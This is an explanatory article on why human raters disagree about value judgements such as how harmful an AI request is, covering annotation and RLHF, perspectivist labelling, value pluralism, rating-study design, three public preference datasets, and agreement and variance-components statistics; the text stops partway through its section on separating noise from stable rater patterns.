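# Explaining why raters disagree on value judgements: individual-difference factors and calibration questionnaires

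## What raters disagree about when they judge values

People who judge the same text, act or AI answer often disagree about how harmful, fair or acceptable it is. Some of that disagreement is error, and some reflects stable differences between people, of the kind psychologists measure with questionnaires and psychometric statistics. The reasons for disagreement matter to AI developers because they train and test their systems on human judgements.

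In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the harm of 150 requests to an AI assistant, assuming it would answer each one helpfully and accurately. The scale ran from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help with trafficking children across borders. Raters relied on their own values to place requests between those ends. Some of the most scattered ratings were for a request asking which tools or objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, perhaps because some raters pictured a nursing student writing an essay and others pictured a teenager alone at night.

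Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues dropped eight people who failed an attention check, and the remaining hundred rated the clear cases much as expected, giving three harmful requests an average of 92 and three harmless ones an average of 7. Their ratings varied most for requests of moderate to fairly high harm.

### How ratings enter an AI system

In annotation, people called raters, or annotators, attach labels to items. In supervised learning, a model learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones, and developers call the labels they take as correct the "ground truth". Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) write in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* that several raters usually label each online comment as toxic or not, and the researcher takes a majority vote, hoping it gives the one correct label.

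Language models learn from human judgements less directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe the stages in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Raters compare pairs of answers or score single ones. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers also use ratings for testing. Li and colleagues, for example, graded AI safety filters by how far their predictions fell from the human scores. Deciding whose ratings count can therefore affect both the system and how it is evaluated.

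A rater who judges whether a tissue slide shows a tumour can be factually wrong. A value judgement is about how good, harmful, fair or acceptable something is, and people may differ on it without making a factual mistake. The level of agreement doesn't show which kind of judgement raters are making, because they can also disagree widely about facts. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) collects cases from medicine in which experts barely agree. It reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia (poor blood supply) from recordings of brain activity. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, pairs of raters labelled AI answers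 as harmful or safe with an average kappa of 0.31. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so the closeness of these figures means little in itself.

Many items mix questions of fact and value. How harmful it is to answer the self-harm question depends partly on whether such information raises anyone's risk, which is a factual question, and partly on how to weigh a small risk against the answer's usefulness to everyone else.

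### Where the disagreement comes from

Two raters may disagree because an item is ambiguous and they have different situations in mind. They may also read the question differently, with one taking "harmful" to mean likely to injure someone and the other taking it to mean offensive. They may differ in strictness (how high or low they score on average) and in scale use (how they turn a judgement into a number). They may value different things, and so consistently disagree about which items are worse. Finally, there may be momentary noise, where a rater answers the same item differently on another day for no lasting reason.

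Other papers classify the causes of disagreement differently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) sorts them by whether they lie in the data, the task or the rater, and stresses that these interact. Zhang and colleagues separate disagreement that would shrink if raters had more context, expertise or time, which they call reducible, from disagreement rooted in differing beliefs, which would remain.

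Differing interpretations of a criterion are the source of disagreement most easily mistaken for differing values. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater understands as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something one can act on. Each may apply their interpretation consistently, so asking the same raters again will not reveal the problem. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a likely case. Three experts rated AI answers on mental health, and there was a large gap of 1.25 standard deviations between the most lenient and the most severe. Differences in strictness or scale use could explain that gap. Stronger evidence comes from the correlation between each expert's scores for empathy and for keeping proper boundaries, which was 0.90 for one expert, 0.40 for another and 0.05 for the third. The experts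 seem to have meant different things by the criteria, though noise in the third expert's ratings would also pull that correlation towards zero.

Noise in a single rater's scores can be large. Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who had scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They chose their cases for inconsistency, so these show that such swings happen but not how often. Xu and Jurgens cite work across four language tasks in which raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that in many such cases the rater had no opinion to report. Survey researchers have known about the problem since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, bore little relation to each other. Zhang and colleagues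 point out that a rater may also have had a change of mind over a long enough interval, so a changed answer is not always noise.

On stable differences in values, *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reviews psychological research in which people from different countries judged the same scenarios differently. In *DisaBench*, each rater gave the highest harm scores to categories close to their own experience of disability. This is suggestive at best, since there were only four raters. It may also reflect knowledge as much as values, because someone who has lived with a harm may notice it where others miss it.

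### From one true label to every rater's answer

For a long time the standard statistical treatment allowed for only one kind of disagreement, error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with patient records, where several observers may record the same feature of a patient differently and nobody has the true answer to check them against. Their model gives each item one hidden true label and each rater a set of error rates. Write y_ri for the label that rater r gives to item i, p(z) for how common the true label z is, and p_r(y | z) for the probability that rater r answers y when the truth is z. The method looks for the values that make the observed labels most probable, that is, which maximise

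$$\prod_i \sum_z p(z) \prod_r p_r(y_{ri} \mid z)$$

The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts from provisional labels and uses them to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time call a request harmful, a third who is right 95% of the time calls it safe, and both labels are equally common. The probability of getting these three labels is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018 if the request is harmful and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152 if it is safe. The request is therefore safe with a probability of 0.152 / 0.170, or about 89%. This is desirable for a diagnosis, but the method has no outside check on who is reliable. It estimates reliability largely from how well each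 rater's labels agree with everyone else's, so a rater whose values differ from those of most others will appear to make mistakes and will lose influence.

Basile and colleagues named the opposing view data perspectivism and distinguished a weak form from a strong one. A weak perspectivist gathers many labels for each item and then reduces them to one, usually by a vote. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels through training and testing, most simply by copying an item into the training set once for every label it received. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) justify perspectivism in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* on the grounds that raters often disagree in ways worth recording and that aggregate labels may misrepresent the population even when the pool of raters is diverse. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) observe in *Will Annotators Disagree?* that when people name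 the values that motivate an argument, a single combined label may hide differences in how they read it. Keeping the labels separate also lets researchers look for patterns among them. In a collection of hate-speech labels that Basile and colleagues describe, grouping the raters by their answers revealed patterns that pointed to their social background.

The weakness of strong perspectivism is that keeping every answer also keeps the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues object that even researchers who want to respect diverse preferences assume that each rating expresses a preference, and the objection seems fair. Voting, tailoring a model to each person and rewriting the question address different problems, and researchers cannot tell from the raw labels which problem they have.

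### Value pluralism

Value pluralism underlies much of this work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) presents it as the view that there are several distinct moral values, which cannot be reduced to one another or to a single "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. For some utilitarians it is happiness, and friendship or liberty matter only so far as they add to it. A pluralist looking at the self-harm request might say that access to knowledge and the protection of life both matter in their own right, so refusing to answer loses something of value even if refusing is correct. Regret over such losses is one of the main arguments for pluralism, since it would be odd to regret choosing more of a thing over less of the same thing. Pluralism does not imply relativism, because a pluralist can still think that some people's values are mistaken.

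Ratings can show that people differ in a stable way, but not how many values there are. Disagreement among raters does not prove pluralism, because two monists who care only about well-being could rate the self-harm request at 20 and at 80 if they guess differently how many of the people who ask it are in danger. Agreement would not refute pluralism either, because the conflict that pluralists describe can occur within one person, and a hundred people might all feel it and reach the same judgement. Philosophers have used moral disagreement more generally to argue against moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral truths which do not depend on what anyone thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* notes that they have also used it to support realism.

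### Four raters and four items

A table of invented ratings, with one row per rater and one column per item, shows what a stable difference looks like. The ratings run from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

| | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Rater 2 | 70 | 90 | 30 | 50 |
| Rater 3 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Rater 4 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

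Raters 1 and 3 both rank the items A, B, C, D, but rater 3 scores each item 20 points lower. They differ only in strictness, with rater 1 averaging 60 and rater 3 averaging 40. Raters 1 and 2 both average 60, but rater 2 ranks B above A and D above C. This is patterned disagreement, which means the differences over particular items that remain after adjusting for strictness. Rater 4 has the same pattern as rater 2 and the same average as rater 3.

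A plain measure of distance would miss all this. Rater 1 is exactly 20 points away from both rater 2 and rater 3 on every item. Raters 1 and 4 differ in both strictness and pattern, but they give identical scores to B and to D because the differences cancel on those items. Averaging also hides disagreement. The item averages are 70, 70, 30 and 30, so A and B tie, although all four raters score them 20 points apart.

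A pattern similar to that of raters 1 and 3 appears in real data. In *DisaBench*, the four raters' median harm scores for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, but the raters ranked the categories of harm almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Each category combines several prompts, so the raters may have disagreed about individual prompts more than this correlation suggests.

The table doesn't show why rater 1 scores higher than rater 3. Rater 1 may think all four items are worse, or may just favour larger numbers. A calibration questionnaire can help. Researchers give each rater this set of questions to help interpret the rater's other answers. (This is unrelated to the calibration of probabilities.) The gap between raters 1 and 3 can be examined with calibration questions, which researchers assume have the same right answer for everyone. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting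 for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, developed such questions for surveys of happiness, where one person may answer 70 and another 80 for the same level of happiness. One question asked about 3,350 people to rate the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. People who see the same circle and report different numbers probably use the scale differently. One person's answers may be higher or lower overall than another's, or more widely spread. If rater 1 also scored circles 20 points higher than rater 3, the gap in their harm ratings would seem to come from how they use the scale.

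To explain why raters 1 and 2 order the items differently, a questionnaire needs questions about what a person holds important, not questions about circles. Li and colleagues gave their raters two established sets of these value questions, a ten-item version of the Schwartz Value Survey and the twenty-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire. These questions have no answer that is right for everyone, and the researcher uses them to measure how raters differ.

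A questionnaire may also contain anchor items, which come from the rating task itself and go to every rater. In the table, every rater judged every item, so all four items serve as anchors. Raters can rarely judge every item in a large dataset. *SimLex-999* (2014), a collection of word pairs rated for similarity, divided 500 people among ten batches and used each person's average on a "consistency set" of pairs to correct for differences in how people used the scale. This correction is fairly safe for similarity, but a high average on anchor items about harm could come from a tendency to choose high numbers or from severe views. Anchor items therefore make raters comparable but don't show why their ratings differ.

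With the full table, a researcher can divide the spread of the ratings into shares and look for a factor, an underlying dimension along which the raters differ. But each cell holds a single rating, so the researcher would need a second round of ratings to tell whether Rater 2 put B above A out of conviction or by mistake.

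## Designing a rating study that can reveal individual differences

Before collecting any ratings, researchers make most of the choices that determine what a rating study can show. Later analysis cannot make up for having only one person rate an item, or for never asking a rater to judge the same item twice. Three large public datasets differ considerably in design. PRISM (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) contains the scores people gave to AI answers in their own conversations. Community Alignment (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) contains people's choices among AI answers. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), people around the world rated how offensive they found social media comments.

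### The rater's own view or a written standard

The instructions need to be decided first, because they determine what a rating means. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a belief set out in guidelines. Researchers studying how people differ need descriptive annotation, whereas prescriptive annotation is for uses such as building a filter to enforce a platform's content policy.

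Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast by randomly assigning 60 raters to three groups of 20, who labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. A third group was asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech but was given only a short definition. Its kappa was 0.15, so the short definition evidently did little to make raters apply a common standard.

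Detailed guidelines therefore remove most of the variation that a study of individual differences is meant to measure. The remaining variation is a mixture of mistakes, gaps in the guidelines and personal views that the guidelines failed to suppress. The descriptive instruction also has a weakness, because it leaves raters to interpret "hateful" for themselves.

One remedy is to give a definition to a random half of the raters, as the D3CODE researchers did. A companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), compared the halves using F, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. For differences between world regions, F was 15.2 with the definition and 19.0 without it. Differing interpretations of the word may account for a small part of the regional gap. But the definition mentioned profanity and insults, so it also indicated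 which considerations should count.

Raters also need to work alone. For *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), a set of tweets with moral labels, two annotators labelled each Portuguese tweet and then discussed their disagreements, which raised their agreement. Discussion is reasonable when the aim is to apply a coding guide, but it overwrites the differences between the two annotators. The English, Italian and Persian tweets had one annotator per language, so nobody can separate the annotators' habits from the effects of language.

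### Items that divide people

A request that every rater scores at 95 can't show how the raters differ. Röttger and colleagues cite research in eight countries which found that people differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but that people in every country judged support for mass murder very harmful. Only items like the sexually explicit language, on which ratings vary, can help explain who differs from whom.

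To select comments for D3CODE, Davani and colleagues used toxicity scores from 0 to 1 from an earlier dataset. Half of the comments had scores around 0.5, where the earlier raters had disagreed most. Another 40% mentioned social groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10% expressed moral sentiments. Raters from different regions disagreed most about the comments on social groups. A score near 0.5 doesn't show why people disagreed, so this method will also select comments that are merely confusing.

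Researchers without earlier ratings can try to use models to predict which items will divide people. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) reports a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variation in ratings, and recommends assigning more raters to items likely to split opinion. But the models often underestimated variation on items where raters took opposing sides, so a study that relied on prediction alone would miss some of the most useful items.

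Choosing contested items exaggerates how much people disagree in general. Suppose a pool of 10,000 comments contains 1,000 contested ones, each with a standard deviation of 25 across raters, and 9,000 clear ones, each with a standard deviation of 5. In a study of 100 contested and 50 clear comments, the average standard deviation would be 18.3, whereas the average for the whole pool is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. Researchers can estimate the pool average by sampling at random within each group and weighting each group's average by its share of the pool, but only if they include some clear items and record how they sampled.

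When raters compare AI answers, the answers must also differ in the values they express. A rater who would prefer a religious answer to a question about grief can show that preference only if one of the answers is religious. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when four answers were sampled from language models in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%, and they used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset. The range of values still depends on how the model interprets "diverse".

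Clear items are also useful as attention checks, but these checks can remove real differences between raters. D3CODE included five supposedly inoffensive comments and excluded anyone who rated even one as offensive. One read "Don't be so hard on yourself. Your life will go on", which an attentive person might well find dismissive. Community Alignment used a safer check, in which only one answer was relevant to the question.

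### Who rates what

In a full design, every rater judges every item. Researchers can then compare any two raters on the same material and separate differences in overall strictness from disagreements about particular items. DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations for safety, is a rare large example.

In a sparse design, each rater judges only some of the items. The study can then include many more items, but raters become harder to compare. If one group rates only batch 1 and averages 60, while another rates only batch 2 and averages 50, the gap may come from how strict the groups are or from the items themselves. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one large group is much stricter than the other, but it doesn't make individual raters comparable. Comparing them across batches requires the batches to have items or raters in common.

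The number of items raters need to share depends on the comparison. Strictness can be estimated through a chain of shared items, even when two particular raters have none in common. Comparing two raters' patterns directly requires many more shared items. When the true correlation is small, the standard error of a correlation based on k shared items is roughly 1/√(k − 3), or 0.38 for 10 items, 0.16 for 40 and 0.08 for 150. In D3CODE each person rated 35 real comments out of 4,554, so under random assignment two raters would share an average of 35 × 35 / 4,554, or about 0.3 comments. They also share the five control comments, but these cannot serve as anchor items because everyone who remained in the study had given them the same answer.

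A practical compromise is to give everyone the same 20 contested items and another 20 drawn at random from a large pool. The shared items make it possible to directly compare raters, and the random items show whether the results hold for other items.

The analysis has to allow for differences between raters and between items. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, do this by giving every rater and every item a separate baseline in the statistical model. When they reanalysed one set of offensiveness ratings, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own, contrary to the original analysis. They suggest that the rater baselines may explain the difference. Estimating these baselines requires a dataset that keeps an identifier for each rater.

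Ignoring rater identifiers also makes results look too certain. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used resampled DICES ratings to simulate comparisons between a good AI system and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the probability of a difference this large arising by chance) was 0.019 when the analysis ignored which rater gave each rating, and 0.045 when it took this into account. In another dataset, each rater had judged a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of the eight measures.

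Research on dividing a fixed budget between raters and items mostly favours more raters per item. Pandita and colleagues recommend this, and *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make results more reproducible. But *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that adding items can be better when the budget is large, under particular assumptions about two-way comparisons. This work is about evaluating AI systems, where differences between raters are mainly a source of uncertainty. A researcher who wants to measure the raters themselves must also consider how many items each rater judges.

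### Repeated items

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) recommends using repeated measures and calibration tasks, and collecting information about the raters, when disagreement seems to come from the raters rather than from unclear items. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) repeatedly asked the same participants about some moral scenarios, including controversial ones, and calculated how stable each person's answers were. Repeating questions lets researchers separate momentary noise from patterned disagreement and, with enough repeats, see which raters are noisier than others.

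A week or two seems a sensible interval before asking raters to judge the same items again, though some won't return. If the repeat comes ten minutes later, raters may remember their first answers and copy them, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After several months, some will have changed their minds.

A reworded duplicate is harder to recognise than an exact repeat, but it measures something slightly different. If a rater scores "How do I pick a lock?" at 30 and "What is the best way to open a lock without a key?" at 50, the gap may be noise or a reaction to the wording. Researchers can tell these apart by including both kinds of duplicate, since any additional disagreement on the reworded items comes from the wording. Contested items are the most useful to repeat, because nearly everyone answers the clear ones consistently.

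### Scores and choices

PRISM's raters scored answers on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. Kirk and colleagues preferred scores to choices partly because scores show how strong a preference is, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but can't turn rankings into scores. They concede that scores are noisier and harder to compare between people.

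Asking raters to choose between items instead of scoring them eliminates the effect of strictness. Raters 1 and 3 in the invented table, who differed only in strictness, would make identical choices between any two of the four items, while rater 2 would still prefer B to A. However, choices give less information than scores. Picking the best of four answers, as in Community Alignment, shows a rater's preference in only three of the six possible pairs, whereas four different scores show it in all six. A choice also can't show that a rater found every answer unacceptable.

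A scale's labels and range also affect ratings. The examples at the two ends of the PluriHarms scale should make raters use it more alike, but they also show raters what extreme harm looks like. D3CODE used a five-point scale starting at 0, from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and regional averages were between about 0.8 and 1.2. With so many answers near the bottom, lenient raters had little room to differ from one another. D3CODE also let raters say that they did not understand a comment, which keeps confusion from being recorded as a mild judgement. People over 50 chose this option more often, so dropping those answers removes a larger share of their data.

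### Raters, questionnaires and privacy

Researchers need a varied sample to find differences between raters, and a representative one to estimate how common those differences are. Variety within countries may matter more than the number of countries. In the D3CODE ratings, Davani and colleagues attributed 39.5% of the variance to individuals and 2.9% to countries, although the individual share reflects how strictly people rate as well as what they value.

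Representative samples are hard to obtain. PRISM has samples matched to the census for the United Kingdom and the United States, but its raters as a whole are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Community Alignment's Indian sample was 69% men, and its raters over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software. In response, Zhang, Milli and colleagues recruited again and identified a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. All three datasets required some English, which excludes many people whose values may differ most from the raters' values.

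PRISM's raters completed a survey before they scored anything, while D3CODE's raters answered a values questionnaire afterwards. Either order could influence the results. Raters who have just agreed that people should comfort those in difficulty may judge cruelty more harshly, and reading 40 unpleasant comments may lead raters to attach more importance to kindness. Randomising the order would reveal such an effect, and holding the two sessions on different days would probably weaken it. Giving the questionnaire first lets researchers learn something about people who drop out, such as the 104 of PRISM's 1,500 survey participants who never went on to a conversation.

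To explain a person's ratings, researchers must link them to personal information, and a detailed profile may identify that person even without a name. Kirk and colleagues used pseudonymous identifiers, checked the text for personal details and prohibited users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain. Davani and colleagues did not ask about sexual orientation, and they set recruitment quotas only for men and women because recording other genders could endanger people in many countries. They therefore cannot say whether sexual orientation or identifying as another gender explains any of the disagreement.

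### Three datasets compared

| | PRISM | Community Alignment | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 3,603 | 4,309 |
| Countries | 38 of residence, 75 of birth | 5 | 21 |
| Items | 68,371 AI answers, mostly to raters' own prompts | Sets of four AI answers, to set prompts and raters' own | 4,554 comments |
| Ratings per rater | About 49 scores on average | Median of 67 choices | 40, including 5 control items |
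| Ratings per item | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | At least 24 |
| Exact repeats | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Questionnaire | Demographics, use of AI, desired AI behaviour, values in the rater's own words | Demographics, political orientation | Demographics, social status, 36 statements on moral values |

PRISM cannot show directly how two people would score the same answer, because each person rated a separate conversation. Kirk and colleagues found seven religious and seven irreligious raters who had asked whether God exists, and report that preferences differed even when the topic was the same. But these raters were still scoring answers from separate conversations, so a low score may reflect a poor answer rather than a demanding rater.

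Community Alignment has the overlap between raters that PRISM lacks, and more choices from each person. It cannot show how strict each rater is, and political orientation is a crude substitute for a measure of values. D3CODE has the best measure of values and many ratings per comment, averaging 31.7 after Maurer and colleagues filtered the data. It suits questions about groups, or about whether people who value care rate comments as more offensive on average, but it is poorly suited to finding which individuals share a pattern because most pairs of raters have no informative comment in common. None of the three datasets includes repeat ratings of the same item by the same person, so none can show how much of a person's deviation from the others would recur.

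### Spending 15,000 ratings

Suppose a researcher can collect 15,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. They could come from 100 raters judging 150 items each, as in PluriHarms, or from 1,500 raters judging 10 each. The 1,500 raters could all judge the same 10 items, or each could judge 10 drawn at random from a pool of 150. Assume that strictness has a standard deviation of 10 across raters, and that the variation left after removing strictness and item averages has a standard deviation of 20.

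| | 100 raters, 150 items | 1,500 raters, same 10 items | 1,500 raters, 10 items each from 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of one rater's strictness | 1.6 | 6.3 | About 6.3 |
| Standard error of one item's average | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Items that two raters share | 150 | 10 | 0.7 on average |
| Raters who judge both of two given items | 100 | 1,500 | 6 on average |

The standard error of a rater's strictness is 20 divided by the square root of the number of items, so it is about 1.6 when each rater judges 150 items and 6.3 when each judges 10. Having 100 raters judge the same 150 items therefore measures each person's strictness much more precisely than having more raters judge 10 items each. It also gives a better chance of discovering factors, because all 100 raters judge every pair of items and the items can cover many topics. If everyone judges the same 10 items, the data can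 support only one or two factors, however many people take part. If each rater instead gets 10 items drawn at random from the pool, an average of six people judge any given pair, and only a model that combines thousands of these weak comparisons could find a pattern.

More raters are better for testing whether a questionnaire predicts strictness, even if each rater judges fewer items. A researcher could collect 15,000 ratings from 100 raters judging 150 items each or from 1,500 raters judging 10 each. Reliability, the share of the variance in raters' scores that comes from stable differences between them, is 100 / (100 + 400/150) = 0.97 with 150 items and 100 / (100 + 400/10) = 0.71 with 10. The expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as about 0.20 with 100 raters and 0.17 with 1,500. But the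 standard errors are about 0.10 and 0.025, so the correlation is only about twice its standard error in the small sample and nearly seven times in the large one. However, the large sample needs 1,500 completed questionnaires instead of 100, and if everyone judges the same 10 items, the result may apply only to those items.

Either plan can produce 3,000 repeated pairs if each person uses 30 of their 150 ratings, or 2 of their 10, to rate earlier items again. That is enough to estimate the typical level of noise, but only the plan with 30 pairs per person would help much to identify which raters are noisy.

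For a researcher who doesn't yet know the factors, having 100 raters judge 150 items each is better. Once the factors are known, having 1,500 raters judge the same well-chosen items will reveal more about who holds which view. The budget could also be split, with 60 people rating 150 items and another 600 rating the 10 that best distinguished the first group. Sixty people is a small sample for finding factors, so the researcher should check that the 10 items still separate people in the second group before relying on them.

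## Splitting disagreement into items, raters and noise

Researchers usually sum up how well raters agree in a single coefficient. Kappa suits labels such as "harmful" and "safe". For numerical ratings, the usual choices are Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC). A low coefficient means that raters disagree, but carelessness, differences in strictness and differences in values can all produce one. Researchers can separate these causes by dividing the variance of the ratings into components, provided that raters judge some items twice.

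### Agreement coefficients

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement about single items with the disagreement in the table as a whole:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical ratings, D_o is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the table. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, and 0 when two ratings of the same item differ as much as two ratings picked at random. In the invented table of four raters and four items, D_o is 533 and D_e is 1,280, so alpha is 0.58.

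The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. The version that researchers most often use to describe a single rater's scores is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{disagreement}}}$$

where the disagreement is the variance among ratings of the same item, including differences in strictness.

A low ICC explains little about why raters disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) report an overall ICC of 0.27 for three psychiatrists who rated AI answers on mental health. About 27% of the variance therefore came from differences between the answers, and the other 73% from the raters and from error. The lowest figures were for keeping proper boundaries, with an ICC of 0.09 and an alpha of −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha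 to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But one of the three hardly varied, giving 332 of the 360 answers the same score, 2 out of 5.

A difference in strictness alone can make alpha negative. If one rater always answers 2 and another always answers 4, they are two points apart on every item, while two ratings picked at random from the whole set are identical about half the time. Alpha is then close to −1, even though the raters never rank two items in opposite orders. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that an AI had written them. The low coefficient therefore seems to reflect a deliberate standard, but seeing this required both the full distribution of scores and the interview.

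The same data can also show quite different levels of agreement depending on the coefficient. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. The correlation between two raters was about 0.17, the ICC was 0.12 and alpha was 0.01. Correlation ignores differences in strictness, which were large here: the raters' averages were 2.9, 3.3 and 4.4 on a five-point scale.

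The ICC also depends on the choice of items. If the variance between items is 400 and the variance from disagreement is 200, the ICC is 400/600, or 0.67. If the researcher replaces the items with contested ones whose averages have a variance of only 50, the ICC falls to 50/250, or 0.20, although the raters disagree as much as before. A study that follows the usual advice to include many contested items will therefore report worse agreement than one that doesn't.

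### The variance-components model

The model treats each rating as a sum. Write y_rit for the rating that rater r gives item i on occasion t:

$$y_{rit} = \mu + a_i + b_r + c_{ri} + e_{rit}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, a_i is how far the item's average lies above or below it, and b_r is the rater's strictness, measured by how far the rater's average lies above or below it. The rater-by-item effect, c_ri, is how much higher or lower this rater places this item than the first three terms predict, and e_rit is momentary noise. For example, the overall mean is 50, item B averages 70 and rater 2 averages 60, so the first three terms predict that rater 2 will give B a score of 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. Rater 2 actually gave it 90, and the extra 10 points are rater 2's own reaction to B, or noise.

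The same calculation for the whole table gives three variances. The item averages of 70, 70, 30 and 30 are each 20 points from the mean, so the item variance is 20², or 400. The rater averages of 60, 60, 40 and 40 give a rater variance of 100. Every remainder is 10 or −10, so the remainder variance is also 100. Disagreement between raters makes up 200 of the total variance of 600, half from strictness and half from pattern.

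These figures describe only the four raters and four items in the table. A researcher who treated those raters and items as samples from larger populations would estimate 489, 89 and 178, because with so few items, each rater's average includes some of that rater's pattern. The correction is negligible in a large study. The calculations below assume a large panel with variances of 400, 100 and 100.

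Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use similar components in their book *Noise* (2021) to analyse judgements such as criminal sentences and insurance premiums.

| Component | What it captures | Term in *Noise* |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Differences between items that raters see alike | None |
| Rater | Strictness | Level noise |
| Rater-by-item | Patterned disagreement | Stable pattern noise |
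| Momentary noise | One rater's variation between occasions | Occasion noise |

They count all three kinds of disagreement as noise because a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. For someone studying differences in values, only the last is noise, and the rater-by-item part is the main thing to explain.

Real rating tables have missing entries, so researchers usually estimate the variances with a mixed model. The model gives each rater, each item and each combination of rater and item its own baseline, and estimates how much each kind of baseline varies. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* uses a model of this kind, with added terms for whether people were seeing an image for the first time or again.

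### Planning a study with generalizability theory

Variance components come from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory uses the components from one study to predict how reliable a study with more raters or more items would be. Sadab and Sakhawat used it to ask how many raters they would need to rank their eight language models. The reliability of a model's average score is

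$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mri}}{n_r n_i}}$$

where m stands for models, r for raters and i for items, and n is the number of each. With 3 raters and 290 sentences, G was 0.34. Reaching the conventional level of 0.8 would take 27 raters. With only three raters, no number of sentences would be enough, because more sentences do nothing to reduce the term for raters who favour different models. An ordinary test on the averaged scores found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of models, whereas a test that treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters found none.

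When a researcher wants to measure the raters themselves, raters and items swap roles. The reliability of a rater's estimated strictness then depends on how many items that rater judges, and adding raters does not improve it.

### Separating noise from stable pattern

A second session makes it possible to separate the rater-by-item effect from noise. When the researcher subtracts a rater's first rating of an item from the second, the item, the strictness and the stable pattern all cancel. What remains is the difference between two draws of noise, so its variance is twice the noise variance:

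$$\text{Var}(y_{ri2} - y_{ri1}) = 2\sigma^2_e$$

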